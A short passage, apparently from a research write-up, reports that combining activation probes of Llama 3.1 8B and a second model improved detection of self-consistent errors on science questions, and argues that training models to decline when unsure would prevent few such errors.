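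When Tan and colleagues combined a probe of Llama 3.1 8B with one that read a second model's internal activity, the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Training a model to decline whenever it is unsure would probably not prevent most of these errors. If newer releases follow the pattern Tan and colleagues found, such training will prevent a smaller share of errors as models improve.
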